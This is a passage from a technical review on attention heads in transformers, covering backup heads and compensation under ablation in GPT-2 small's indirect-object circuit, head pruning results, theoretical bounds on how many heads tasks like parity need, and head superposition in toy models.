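where $p_i$ is the probability that the intact model gives to token $i$, $\bar v$ is the average change weighted by those probabilities, and the outer average runs over prompts. Changes to likely tokens count most, and raising all logits equally counts as no change. Because the formula squares the changes, a high score doesn't reveal whether the head helps or harms the right answer.

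The method needs no gradients. For the 141 candidate heads in GPT-2 small, it takes 283 ablated runs per prompt. Ablating each candidate together with one name mover at a time takes 567 runs and misses any effect that appears only when two or more name movers are ablated.

The argument for removing the primary heads first rests on a constructed example. Let $q$ be 1 when the primary heads are present and 0 when they are not. Head $b$ is a backup and head $n$ does nothing. Both have an activation of 1, which ablation sets to 0. The logits are

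$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \big[q + (1-q)\,a_b\big]\,w$$

where $a_b$ is the backup's activation and $w$ is the push towards the answer. In the intact model, $q = 1$ and the bracket equals 1 whatever $a_b$ is. Ablating $b$ therefore changes nothing, and the gradient with respect to $a_b$ is zero. The same is true of $n$, which doesn't appear in the formula at all. The two heads therefore look the same by activation, gradient and single-ablation effect. Once the primary heads are gone, $q = 0$ and the bracket equals $a_b$, so ablating $b$ removes the whole push while ablating $n$ still does nothing.

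### How well it finds the backups

Gong and colleagues tested how well several rankings of heads picked out the eight backup heads that Wang and colleagues had listed. They scored each ranking by its AUC, the chance that one of these eight, chosen at random, ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Ranking of heads | Model state used | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | Intact | 0.603 |
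| AtP\* gradient estimate | Intact | 0.665 |
| Ablation effect after the removal | Name movers removed | 0.758 |
| CoAx | Both | 0.941 |
| Change in the AtP\* estimate | Both | 0.938 |
| Change in direct effect on the two names | Both | 0.971 |
| Ratio of the two ablation effects | Both | 0.984 |
| Activity correlated with the name movers | Intact | 0.93 |
| Attention to the right name | Intact | 0.96 |

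Comparing the two states matters more than the choice of score, since even a gradient estimate does almost as well as CoAx once researchers take the difference. The last two rows also show the limits of the constructed example, because a head's attention pattern can reveal that it is a backup even when its effects in the intact model don't. Unlike using correlated activity, using attention this way requires knowing what a name mover attends to.

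Despite an AUC of 0.941, CoAx ranked only four of the eight backups in its top eight heads and six in its top twenty. Some of the other highly ranked heads may be real backups that Wang and colleagues missed, because their cut-off was arbitrary.

The comparison also favours methods that remove the name movers, because Wang and colleagues had used the same removal to find the backups. To check this, Gong and colleagues used the intact model alone to build a second list of heads that attend to the right name and copy it but contribute little to the answer. Three of its five heads were on the original list, and the other two were heads 11.1 and 11.6. CoAx scored 0.983 on this list, and single ablation scored 0.444.

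As another control, Gong and colleagues tested whether any damage of the same size would expose the backups. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those at a similar depth in the model whose removal changed the output about as much as removing the name movers did. With the 16 closest matches as the primary set, CoAx scored only about 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are removed.

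They then tested whether the selected heads compensate for the removal. They removed the name movers and froze other heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that these heads couldn't respond. Freezing the eight documented backups lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, and freezing CoAx's top eight lowered it by 0.90. Freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, with wide variation. The 0.57 drop is about half of the backups' gain in direct contribution. Freezing a head's output doesn't undo the rescaling by layer normalisation, and other heads may have compensated for the freezing.

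CoAx also helped to complete the circuit, though this is weaker evidence because a circuit can match the model's response without containing the right heads. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers from both the model and a circuit without backups, and compared how far the logit difference changed in each. The two changes differed by 0.47. Adding CoAx's top eight heads to the circuit reduced this gap to 0.24, compared with 0.30 for the documented circuit and 0.50 with random heads added. But adding the heads with the largest ablation effects after the removal reduced it to 0.18, even though ranking heads by that measure is much worse at finding the backups.

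Removing the selected heads also gave a mixed result. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and CoAx's top eight heads, then compared the outcome on each prompt with the outcome of removing the name movers and the documented backups. The logit differences were 0.99 apart on average, only a little closer than the 1.24 when random heads replaced CoAx's selection. The full output distributions matched better, with a KL divergence of 0.17 against 0.47 for random heads.

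The evidence is weaker outside this circuit. Across four kinds of primary head in GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between CoAx scores and the repair measured by freezing averaged only 0.12. In eight other models, removing the heads CoAx selected along with the main induction heads damaged induction more than removing random heads did, by an average factor of 6.7. However, heads selected using an AtP\* estimate from the intact model caused similar damage, with an average factor of 6.9.

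### The dose law

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026) disputes the idea that ablation switches anything on. It argues that later components already respond to the signal that ablation removes, and that they keep responding at the same rate when the signal shrinks. An ablation tests only one reduced value of the signal, so it can't distinguish a component that switches on from one that changes steadily.

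The experiment varies the signal by degrees. It uses pairs of IOI sentences, $x$ and $x'$, that differ only in that the two names have changed places. The signal comes from two of the name movers, 9.6 and 9.9, which together form the "core". Their outputs take the value

$$h(\lambda) = \frac{h(x) + h(x')}{2} + \lambda\,\frac{h(x) - h(x')}{2}$$

The core has its normal output at a dose of $\lambda = 1$, its output for the other sentence at $\lambda = -1$, and the midpoint of the two, which favours neither name, at $\lambda = 0$.

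At each dose, a second intervention measures what a later head contributes. It replaces that head's output with its output on the partner sentence, where the core has received the mirror-image dose. The head's contribution $E$ is the amount by which this lowers the logit difference. The proposed law is a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The constant "own" is the head's contribution at the midpoint, when the core supplies no information about the answer. The slope $\gamma$ is how much this contribution changes with the core's signal. A component with a negative slope is a counterweight, which contributes more to the right answer as the core contributes less, while one with a positive slope is a relay, which passes the core's signal on.

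The test could use ten heads in layers 10 and 11, because a change in layer 9 can reach them. The table gives their slopes over 300 sentence pairs, for doses between −1 and 1.

| Head | Role according to Wang and colleagues | Slope | Fits the law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 | Yes |
| 11.2 | Backup | −0.127 | Yes |
| 10.2 | Backup | −0.084 | Yes |
| 11.6 | Not in the circuit | −0.058 | Yes |
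| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.055 | Yes |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | −0.035 | No, curved |
| 11.9 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes |
| 10.10 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes |
| 10.6 | Backup | −0.012 | No, flat |
| 10.1 | Backup | −0.004 | No, flat |

All seven heads that fit are counterweights. The study labels head 11.6 a backup, but it is not among the eight backups that Wang and colleagues listed. Head 11.10 seems to be an exception because it responds to the core mainly through 10.7. With 10.7 included in the core, the response of 11.10 followed a straight line.

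The weights partly predict the slopes. Across the ten heads, slopes tend to be steeper when the core's output aligns more closely with what the head's query weights read, with a rank correlation of 0.82. Alignment with the key and value weights shows no such relation. This is consistent with the core's output influencing where later heads attend, though ten heads are a small sample.

The study also applied this test to four larger models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, as they judged whether a statement was true. The core was one or two MLP neurons, which accounted for just over half of the measured effect. Of 81 later components, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. Most were single neurons, in line with what Rushing and Nanda had described. The study chose components that write words about truth or falsehood, so the proportions may not hold for other components.

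A line is a good approximation here, but the results don't establish that the relationship is linear. On IOI, lines fitted to doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the responses at the doses halfway between them well, but any smooth curve through those points might do the same. In the four larger models, a quadratic curve predicted the responses at the halfway doses more accurately than the line did. At doses below −1, which go beyond a full swap, most responses level off and the line no longer applies. The count of seven also depends on the analysis. All ten heads fit with a different reference for the intact model, and two of the reachable heads no longer count if the data at $\lambda = 1$ are left out.

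### Where the two accounts conflict

Much of the disagreement is about terminology. Gong and colleagues call a backup dormant because ablating it in the intact model has little effect. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* calls the response standing because its slope is the same before and after the ablation. A head can fit both descriptions. For example, if own is 1 and $\gamma$ is −1, the head contributes nothing in the intact model ($\lambda = 1$), half a point at $\lambda = 0.5$ and a full point when the other head is fully ablated ($\lambda = 0$).

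The constructed backup in Gong and colleagues' proof behaves this way if $q$ can take values between 0 and 1. Its contribution, $(1-q)\,w$, is linear in $q$. The backup counts as dormant under one definition and as a counterweight under the other.

A head with a negative slope can still support the right answer. In the intact model, the eight backups together contributed 0.57 in its favour. The negative slope means only that they contribute less when the core contributes more.

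If the head acted as a switch, its contribution would stay near zero as the signal weakened, then rise once the signal fell below some level. Gong and colleagues also scaled the name movers down in quarters. The average loss from ablating a backup head was 0.047 with the name movers intact, then 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104, the last with the name movers gone. These nearly equal steps support the dose law. But both studies average over many prompts, and switches that flip at different levels on different prompts would also average out to a slope.

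The two studies conflict more directly over particular heads. Gong and colleagues present head 10.6 as their example of a dormant backup, since its direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when they removed the name movers, but its response was flat in the dose experiment. Gong and colleagues zeroed three name movers and measured only the direct effect on the logits, while the dose experiment swapped the outputs of two and included effects through later layers. Running both measurements under the same intervention would resolve the conflict.

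Heads 10.1 and 10.6 are two of the four backups that most resemble name movers. The backups with the steepest slopes, 11.2 and 10.2, are among those that resemble them least. The dose law therefore has the least support for the heads that best match the usual picture of a backup. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* acknowledges that its results don't rule out the possibility that a component with almost no response in the intact model activates under ablation.

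The accounts also differ on which heads compensate most. Head 10.7 has about two thirds of the summed slopes in the table, while the eight backups supplied almost half of the compensation when Gong and colleagues measured direct contributions. The slopes are not strict shares, because one head's total effect can include another's. Still, a researcher who looks only for heads that start copying would miss much of the recovery.

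### What "sufficient" means when heads compensate

Gong and colleagues also removed the name movers and the documented backups separately and together, which gives the four scores needed to test for redundancy.

| Heads removed | Remaining logit difference | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.57 | 0 |
| Three name movers | 2.29 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 2.27 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 1.27 | 1.30 |

The joint loss of 1.30 is 1.9 times the sum of the eleven heads' separate losses (0.67). The two groups are therefore redundant. The model keeps nearly 90% of its logit difference with either group removed, so each seems sufficient without the other.

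However, about half of the logit difference remains when both groups are removed, so other heads contribute to each of these results. The two groups together account for only 1.30 points. Keeping just the name movers preserves 1.00 of those points, and keeping just the backups preserves 1.02. The groups appear equally capable in this test, although the name movers contribute more than four times as much directly in the intact model.

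If backup heads switch on when another head is removed, their score after the removal measures an ability that the intact model hardly uses. If the dose law holds, a head contributes $\text{own} + \gamma$ in the intact model and about $\text{own}$ when an ablation puts the core at the midpoint. Testing without the core then overstates a counterweight's normal contribution and understates a relay's. Mean ablation lands near the midpoint for the median sentence pair, but for head 9.6 it falls outside the range from −1 to 1 in 40% of pairs.

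Researchers who claim that a head is sufficient need to report which other components were missing during the test. They can also check whether the head's ordinary output is enough by removing its peers while fixing its output at the value it had in the intact model. If the behaviour survives the removal when the head's output can change but fails when it is fixed, the head was sufficient because it compensated.

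### Checking for compensation

Researchers can combine the methods of these studies into one procedure. It starts from a group of heads that seem to carry the operation.

1. Remove the whole group and compare the loss with the sum of the heads' direct effects. A much smaller loss, such as 0.28 against 2.52 for the name movers, suggests compensation. Use at least two replacement values, because the size of the loss can depend on them.
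2. Repeat the removal with the final normalisation scale fixed at its intact value. Any recovery that disappears came from rescaling.
3. With the group removed, measure the direct effect and the ablation effect of every other head again, and rank the heads by the change. Keep the sign, so that heads that merely oppose the answer less also appear on the list.
4. Remove other groups that do similar damage at a similar depth. If the same heads rise in the ranking, they are responding to damage in general.
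5. Remove the original group again and freeze the candidates at their intact outputs. If the logit difference falls further than it does with random heads frozen, the candidates carry part of the repair.
6. Remove the group and the candidates separately and together. If much of the behaviour survives the joint removal, add the candidates to the removed group and return to step 3.
7. Weaken the original group in several steps and plot each candidate's contribution on individual prompts. A steady change points to a counterweight, and a sudden one to a switch.

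## Whether the task needs several heads

Even a complete check for compensation applies only to the model tested. If GPT-2 small copies names with three heads, the task may require three, or training may have produced three where one would have been enough. Researchers have studied this question by pruning trained models to see how many heads they can lose, and by proving how many heads a layer needs to compute a given function.

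### Pruning translation models and BERT

*Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* reports pruning experiments on two models. The first translates English into French and has 16 heads in each attention layer. It has six layers each of encoder self-attention (within the source sentence), decoder self-attention (within the translation) and encoder–decoder attention (from the translation to the source). The second is BERT, a 2018 Google language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, fine-tuned to judge how two sentences are logically related.

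Michel and colleagues first removed heads one at a time. Removing a head changed the BLEU translation score significantly for only eight of the encoder's 96 heads, and in four of those cases the score improved. They then reduced one layer at a time to a single head. They chose the best head on one test set and measured the change in BLEU on another, to avoid picking a head that just happened to suit the test sentences.

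| Layer | Encoder self-attention | Encoder–decoder attention | Decoder self-attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.96 | +0.02 | +0.03 |
| 2 | −0.57 | +0.09 | −0.13 |
| 3 | −0.45 | −0.42 | 0.00 |
| 4 | −0.30 | −0.60 | −0.31 |
| 5 | −0.32 | −2.75 | −0.66 |
| 6 | −0.67 | −18.89 | −0.03 |

Half of these 18 changes are statistically significant, but only three exceed one point. In BERT, accuracy fell by no more than 0.96 percentage points for any layer, and none of the losses was significant.

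Each of these tests left the other layers intact. When Michel and colleagues pruned heads throughout the model, they could remove about 20% from the translation model and 40% from BERT before performance dropped sharply. Pruning did the most damage in encoder–decoder attention. Removing more than 60% of those heads ruined the translations, but the model still scored around 30 BLEU after 80% of the self-attention heads were removed from either the encoder or the decoder. The decoder gets all its information about the source sentence through encoder–decoder attention, which may explain the difference.

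Michel and colleagues also pruned a smaller translation model after each epoch of training. In the first two epochs, performance fell in proportion to the number of heads removed, which suggests that all heads mattered about equally. From the tenth epoch, the model kept 85% to 90% of its score with up to 40% of its heads removed. The split between important and unimportant heads therefore develops during training and can't be inferred from the task alone.

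### Pruning with retraining

If heads are removed from a model after training, the remaining heads can't adapt. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) let them adapt by continuing to train the model during pruning, with each head's output multiplied by a trainable gate and a penalty for every open gate. They started from trained English–Russian translation models with 48 encoder heads and froze the decoder so that it couldn't compensate for the removed heads. Ten encoder heads were enough to stay within 0.15 BLEU of the full model on news and similar text, and four were enough to stay within 0.25 BLEU on film subtitles.

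Most of the surviving heads had recognisable functions, such as attending to the next word or to a verb's object. When few heads remained, some took on additional functions. For instance, heads that had attended to neighbouring words also began to track grammatical relations. The model could therefore work with more than one division of functions among its heads.

Voita and colleagues then pruned all three kinds of attention. For each pruned model, they trained a new model from scratch with the same number of heads in each layer.

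| Text | Heads left (of 144) | BLEU, pruned | BLEU, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| News (full model: 29.6) | 75 | 29.62 | 29.47 |
| | 58 | 29.36 | 28.95 |
| | 36 | 29.06 | 28.56 |
| | 26 | 28.90 | 28.41 |
| Subtitles (full model: 32.4) | 104 | 32.24 | 32.23 |
| | 61 | 32.23 | 31.98 |
| | 28 | 32.27 | 31.84 |

The pruned models did better in every row, by up to half a point. Since both models in a row have the same heads, the difference must come from how they were trained. Extra heads can help a model reach a good solution during training, even if it doesn't need them afterward. Consistent with this, Singh and colleagues found that a network with one induction head learned the task more slowly than one with eight.

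### Pruning in newer models

Work on a more recent model gives weaker evidence about whether a task needs several heads, because it replaces heads instead of deleting them. *HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model from Alibaba. When the model had to find a fact in a long text, only a few heads in each layer contributed much to the right answer. The researchers kept ordinary attention for the heads that mattered most for retrieval, switched the rest to linear attention, which condenses the earlier text into a memory of fixed size, and retrained the model.

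With seven linear heads for every ordinary one, the model matched the overall performance of a design that converted three of every four whole layers to linear attention. So roughly an eighth of the heads may be enough for exact retrieval from earlier text. But the linear heads remained active, so the result doesn't show that the model could work without them.

A toy model in *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) suggests that the minimum number of heads may depend on how many hidden features the data contains. With $F$ features, pruning could remove all but about $F$ heads without much loss. The experiment rescaled the remaining heads' output to make up for the missing ones.

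### One head is enough if it is wide enough

In theory, a single head followed by a neural network can approximate almost any function. *The Effect of Attention Head Count on Transformer Approximation* (Yu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple way to do this. Each token's vector goes into its own block of coordinates, and the head attends equally to every position. The resulting average contains every token's vector, divided by the number of tokens, and the network computes the function from it.

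This requires a very wide head. For a text of 1,024 tokens with 768 numbers each, the head would need 786,432 dimensions, whereas a head in GPT-2 small has 64. With unlimited precision, a narrow head could pack the tokens into successive digits of one number. Any proof that a task needs several heads must therefore assume a limit on the head's width, its precision or the computation that follows it.

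### What a single average loses

This example shows why width and precision matter. Suppose a head must pass on two names, a giver and a recipient, and writes a single number for each name: 1 for Mary, 2 for Anna and 3 for John. If it attends equally to Mary and John, it writes their average, 2, the same number it would write for Anna alone.

Giving each name its own coordinate solves this problem. The average of Mary and John is then (0.5, 0, 0.5), which can't be confused with Anna's (0, 1, 0). But the average is the same whether Mary gives to John or John gives to Mary. Attention weights of 0.7 on the giver and 0.3 on the recipient would distinguish the two cases, but the recipient's signal would be less than half as strong as the giver's, and a later component that picks the strongest name would always pick the giver. The weights sum to one, so strengthening one name weakens the other.

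Two heads avoid the trade-off. Each can attend fully to one of the names and write it to separate coordinates.

### Two tasks for one head

Hsu and Xu (2026), in *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation*, prove a general result of this kind. The input is a list of $n$ whole numbers between 1 and $M$. A linear classifier must read the smallest number from the head's output, and another must read the largest. Their Theorem 1 states that if one head supports both, then

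$$d\,(1+p+\log_2 \ell)\;\ge\;\text{the smaller of } 1+\sqrt{M-1} \text{ and } (n-1)/2$$

where the right-hand side is rounded down to a whole number, $d$ is the dimension of the head's value vectors, $p$ is the number of binary digits after the point in each coordinate, and $\ell$ is the greatest length a value vector may have. Either the dimension or the precision must therefore grow with the size of the problem. With two heads, a dimension of about $8\ln M$ is enough for each, and every coordinate can be 1 or −1.

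The proof relies on a head giving each number a fixed attention weight before normalisation. Any $M$ numbers always include about $\sqrt{M}$ whose weights steadily rise or steadily fall as the numbers increase. If the weights rise, small numbers receive little attention when larger ones are present. A classifier can then find the minimum only if each small number's value vector stands out from those of all the larger numbers, which takes many dimensions or very fine differences between the vectors. If the weights fall, the same problem arises for the maximum.

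The bound is too weak to be informative about heads of realistic size. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens as $M$ and its maximum input of 1,024 tokens as $n$, the right-hand side is 225. A head with 64 dimensions, eight binary digits and vectors no longer than 1 gives 576 on the left, so the theorem doesn't rule it out, though such a head may still be unable to do both tasks.

Theorem 1 also assumes linear classifiers and exact answers, and leaves out positional information and layer normalisation. In most transformers, an MLP follows the attention layer, and Hsu and Xu say it is unclear whether their bound would hold with a nonlinear readout.

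### Exclusive-or

A second task gives an exact count of the heads needed. The exclusive-or (XOR) of two bits is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The XOR of $n$ bits, also called parity, is 1 if the number of ones is odd.

One head with a linear readout can't compute even the two-bit case. The readout is a fraction whose denominator, the sum of the attention weights before normalisation, is always positive, so the sign depends only on the numerator. The numerator is a sum of terms that each depend on at most one bit, which means that

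$$N(0,0)+N(1,1)=N(0,1)+N(1,0)$$

For XOR, both terms on the right must be positive and neither term on the left can be positive, so the two sides can't be equal. This is true however wide or precise the head is.

Two heads can do the task. For example, the first head can give ones 99 times as much weight as zeros and write the weighted average of the bits. The second can give zeros 99 times as much weight as ones and write minus its own weighted average.

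| Input | First head | Second head | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both bits 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bits differ | 0.99 | −0.01 | 0.98 |
| Both bits 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026), in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, extend this to any number of bits by showing that $k$ heads can compute the parity of $k$ bits but not of $k+1$. Multiplying out the denominators makes every term a product of $k$ factors that each depend on at most one bit. With $k+1$ bits, every term is therefore independent of at least one bit, and the terms cancel as in the two-bit case. The paper also shows that almost all functions of $n$ bits need a number of heads that grows at least in proportion to $2^n/n^2$, although the proof doesn't identify a specific example.

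These results assume one attention layer with no MLP. Hsu and Xu relax this by letting a polynomial of degree $D$ read the output of $H$ heads. Parity of $n$ bits then requires

$$D \times H \ge n$$

and they prove that any combination satisfying this is enough. For two bits, one head and a polynomial of degree 2 will do. If the head simply averages the bits, its output $z$ is 0, 0.5 or 1, and $z(1-z)$ is positive only when the bits differ. Two neurons in an MLP could make the same distinction, so the parity theorems don't show that a transformer with MLPs needs several heads for XOR. They apply more directly to attention-only models with a single layer.

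### When a neural network follows the heads

The lower bound of Yu and colleagues allows for a neural network after attention. Their tasks require the model to find $D$ separate features of a sequence and combine them, for example its largest and smallest values. With $D$ heads of only two dimensions each, the size of network needed for a given accuracy does not grow steeply with the length of the input. With $s<D$ heads of dimension $n$ and a sequence of length $T$, the number of parameters needed for an error of $\epsilon$ grows at least as fast as $(1/\epsilon)^k$, where

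$$k=\frac{T/4-s-D+1}{(n+1)s+1}-1$$

The exponent $k$ depends heavily on the width of the heads. For example, with four features, three heads and 1,024 tokens, $k$ is 24 if each head has two dimensions, so halving the error multiplies the minimum number of parameters by about 17 million. If each head has 64 dimensions, $k$ is about 0.28, and halving the error multiplies that minimum by only 1.2. At this length, the theorem therefore shows a severe bottleneck for narrow heads and almost none for heads as wide as GPT-2's. It also assumes a single layer with bounded weights and no layer normalisation.

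### The rank of a head

Transformers usually divide a fixed width among their heads because wide heads take a lot of compute. GPT-2 small splits 768 dimensions into 12 heads of 64. Each head's QK and OV matrices have a rank of at most 64, so the head can compare tokens along at most 64 independent directions and write to at most 64.

This limit can create a need for several heads even when they all attend to the same place. If two heads have the same attention pattern $A$, their combined output is

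$$A\,x\,W_1 + A\,x\,W_2 = A\,x\,(W_1+W_2)$$

where $x$ holds the token vectors as rows. The two together act as one head whose OV matrix can have twice the rank. A task that involves copying along 100 independent directions would need two 64-dimensional heads but only one 128-dimensional head. In that case, the number of heads reflects how the designers divided the width.

Limits on the QK matrix can be harder to make up for. According to Yu and colleagues, Amsel and colleagues found that in a task that involves finding a vector's nearest neighbour, the number of heads needed grows exponentially if each head's rank is too low. At a fixed total width, adding heads lowers the rank of each one and can make such a task harder. But Hsu and Xu cite work by Adler, who found that splitting a fixed budget of query and key dimensions among many heads lets a layer store more relationships between tokens,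 because the relationships interfere less with one another. Whether several narrow heads are better than one wide head therefore depends on the task.

### Heads or layers

Extra layers can also reduce the number of heads needed. The lower bound for induction by Sanford and colleagues applies only to models with one layer. In these models, heads × dimension × precision must grow with the length of the input. In the proof, Alice knows half the tokens and Bob knows the rest. For each head, Alice can summarise her tokens in one vector and one normalising number. If the model can retrieve any of Alice's tokens for Bob, these summaries must contain enough bits to describe all of them.

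The proof depends only on the total number of bits, so one wide head is as good as several narrow ones. It also doesn't rule out models of ordinary size, since twelve 64-dimensional heads with 16 bits of precision provide 12,288 bits, many more than the thousand or so tokens in GPT-2's longest input. So the theorem alone doesn't explain why Elhage and colleagues found no induction heads in their one-layer models.

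*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two layers with one head each, and no MLPs, are enough for basic induction. A harder version requires the model to match the last $k$ tokens instead of only the last one. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) cites an argument that models with few layers need a number of heads proportional to $k$ for this version, and a three-layer construction that needs only one head per layer for any $k$. The paper itself shows that two layers are enough.

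The number of heads a task needs can depend on the position from which the answer is read. Hsu and Xu describe a task by Tesfaye and colleagues in which the input is two tokens, a 1 or a 2 that selects one of them, and then a fixed marker. If a linear classifier has to read the selected token at the marker, one head isn't enough but two are. If it can read the answer at the selector's position, the proof that one head isn't enough no longer applies, because the head's query can then depend on the selector. In a deeper model, an earlier layer could also bring information about the selector to the marker.

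Yu and colleagues conjecture that a deeper model needs at least $D$ heads in total across its layers for efficient computation. Their experiments with two-layer models fit this, but they have not proved it. Rajaraman and colleagues leave open whether some specific function needs exponentially many heads in a one-layer model but far fewer in a model with several layers.

### Retraining with fewer heads

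The most direct test of whether a task needs several heads is to retrain the model with fewer heads and the same number of parameters. This is easy because one 768-dimensional head has as many attention parameters as twelve 64-dimensional ones. Voita and colleagues didn't keep the parameter count fixed when they trained models from scratch, since removing heads also removed parameters. However, they cite a comparison from the original transformer paper in which a translation model with eight heads scored almost one BLEU point higher than a model of the same size with one head.

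Yu and colleagues ran a cleaner test on an artificial task, in which the model had to find the largest value of a sequence along each of four directions and add the four results. The error grew with sequence length when the model had fewer than four heads and almost disappeared when it had four. Every head in the main experiment had the same width, so models with more heads were also wider, but the pattern was similar when the total width stayed at about 32. In their experiments on text retrieval and image classification, performance stopped depending on input length at about 12 and 10 heads per layer, respectively. Each added head also made these models wider, so the results don't separate the effect of the number of heads from that of width.

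A successful run is more informative than a failed one. If a model with one head learns the task, the task doesn't need more. If it fails, one head might be unable to represent the solution, or training might not have found it. A training failure becomes less likely if the model still fails with several random seeds and longer training, and a theorem could rule it out by showing that one head in the same architecture can't represent the solution.

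For the name movers in GPT-2 small, this test would also have to account for depth. The three main ones are in layers 9 and 10, so a model with one wide head in every layer could still copy names with two heads. The five retrained models that He and colleagues examined don't show whether the task needs several heads, because all of them had 12 heads per layer. A better experiment would train several models with only the late layers reduced to one head, then remove the copying heads singly and together. If the models solved IOI as well as before with a single copying head, the three in GPT-2 small would be a product of its architecture and training.

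## Operations spread over heads, and heads with several operations

The ablation and patching tests, and retraining a model with fewer heads, all use the attention head as the unit to count. But heads are a feature of the architecture, and training may spread one operation over several heads or put several operations in one head.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "head superposition" only when a layer represents more attention operations than it has heads, by spreading each operation over several heads. The paper distinguishes this stronger claim from spreading alone because a layer with more heads than operations could also spread an operation over several heads.

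### Why one OV circuit is not enough

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* introduced the idea with a toy model of skip-trigrams. A skip-trigram, written [A]…[B] → [C], is a pattern in which token C follows token B if token A occurred earlier. The researchers trained small one-layer transformers on random sequences in which certain skip-trigrams were more common than chance.

Anthropic uses the term OV-incoherent for patterns that share their first token but need different outputs, for example [0]…[1] → [4] and [0]…[2] → [5]. After a 0, the token 1 should lead to 4 and the token 2 should lead to 5. A head can attend from either 1 or 2 back to the 0, but its OV circuit receives only the vector at the attended position, so it writes the same output in both cases.

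Suppose the vocabulary has six tokens, all with a logit of 0 before the head acts. If the head adds 6 to the logits of both 4 and 5 whenever it attends to a 0, the right token and the wrong one each get a probability of just under 50%.

When the data contained more of these patterns than the models had heads, the trained models spread each pattern over at least two heads. Anthropic concluded that looking at a head in isolation can mislead.

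### Two heads that add and cancel

The researchers did not yet know what algorithm the heads used. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) describes the algorithm for a simpler model with two heads. One head always attends to the current token and raises the logit of the token that would complete the pattern, whether or not a 0 has occurred. If a 0 has occurred, the other head attends to it and writes nothing. Otherwise, it attends to the current token and cancels what the first head wrote.

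With contributions of 6 points, the two heads produce the following logits.

| Context | Adding head | Cancelling head | Logit of 4 | Logit of 5 | Probability of the completing token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 … 1 | +6 to 4 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 98.8% |
| 0 … 2 | +6 to 5 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 98.8% |
| 3 … 1 | +6 to 4 | −6 to 4 | 0 | 0 | 16.7% |
| 3 … 2 | +6 to 5 | −6 to 5 | 0 | 0 | 16.7% |

Without a 0, all six tokens are equally likely, as they should be in random data.

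The cancelling head can check for a 0 through ordinary attention. Its QK circuit can give a match score of 20 to a 0, 10 to the current token and 0 to everything else. The softmax then puts almost all the attention on the 0 if there is one, and on the current token otherwise.

Ablation and patching would each single out a different head here. If a researcher zero-ablates each head on the context 0 … 1, removing the adding head lowers the logit of 4 from 6 to 0, while removing the cancelling head changes nothing. If the researcher instead patches in outputs from the context 3 … 1, patching the adding head has no effect because its output is the same in both contexts. Patching the cancelling head lowers the logit of 4 from 6 to 0. Ablation therefore detects the adding head's operation, which is to predict what follows a 1, and patching detects the cancelling head's operation, which is to make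 this prediction depend on the 0.

Anthropic found that in trained models each head handles a different subset of the skip-trigrams, instead of one head doing all the adding and the other all the cancelling.

### Whether the toy model shows superposition

The two-head solution undermines the original interpretation. A copying head and a negative copying head can handle a large number of these patterns with no loss, so the model does not have to fit many operations into too few heads. It seemed to only because the researchers had counted each skip-trigram as a separate operation. Anthropic wrote that it was no longer certain that "attention head superposition" was the best description.

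Even the need for two heads depends on the setup. The toy models had trivial embeddings. In an ordinary transformer, the residual stream also carries the current token directly to the output, and trained embeddings could replace the adding head through this route, so one cancelling head would be enough. *Gated Attention Blocks*, a study on the same kind of data, describes training a modified attention block to reproduce the original block's outputs, with gates on the QK circuits and a penalty that favours few active gates. Each pattern that had been spread over several heads then mapped to a single modified head.

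A later toy model avoids the objection by fixing the number of operations in advance. In a January 2024 update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online publication, researchers generated five artificial heads with sparse attention patterns and sparse OV weights. They applied these heads to random residual streams, passed the result through a ReLU (a function that sets negative values to zero), and trained a model with fewer heads to reproduce the output. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the five operations ended up in superposition over two heads.

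This toy model has more operations than heads, but its five attention patterns were random, whereas a real head has to compute its pattern from queries and keys. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, a study of attention heads in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, write that it isn't clear whether toy models of this kind capture anything that occurs in real heads.

### Heads that only make sense together

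*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (ICML 2026) studies transformers trained on sequences generated by several independent hidden factors, a setting between toy models and language models. To predict the next token, the model has to update its estimate of each factor separately, and theory specifies exactly what each update should be. The model also represents the factors in orthogonal subspaces of the residual stream, so one might expect each factor to have its own heads.

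Training did not always produce that division. Some heads specialised in one factor, some combined with others to update one factor, and some contributed to several. The arrangement depended on the properties of the data, the number of heads and the course of training.

The reason is that the task constrains only the heads' total contribution. For example, suppose that the update for some factor should take 0.6 of its input from one earlier position and 0.4 from another. One head can attend to the two positions with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Two heads can also do it, with weights of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.7), if each writes the factor at half strength:

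$$0.5 \times (0.9,\ 0.1) + 0.5 \times (0.3,\ 0.7) = (0.6,\ 0.4)$$

Neither head's attention pattern looks right by itself, although the sum is exact. The paper proposes a measure called effective subspace attention, which combines attention patterns with what the OV circuits write into a given subspace. This measure recovers the heads' total contribution when their individual patterns can't be interpreted.

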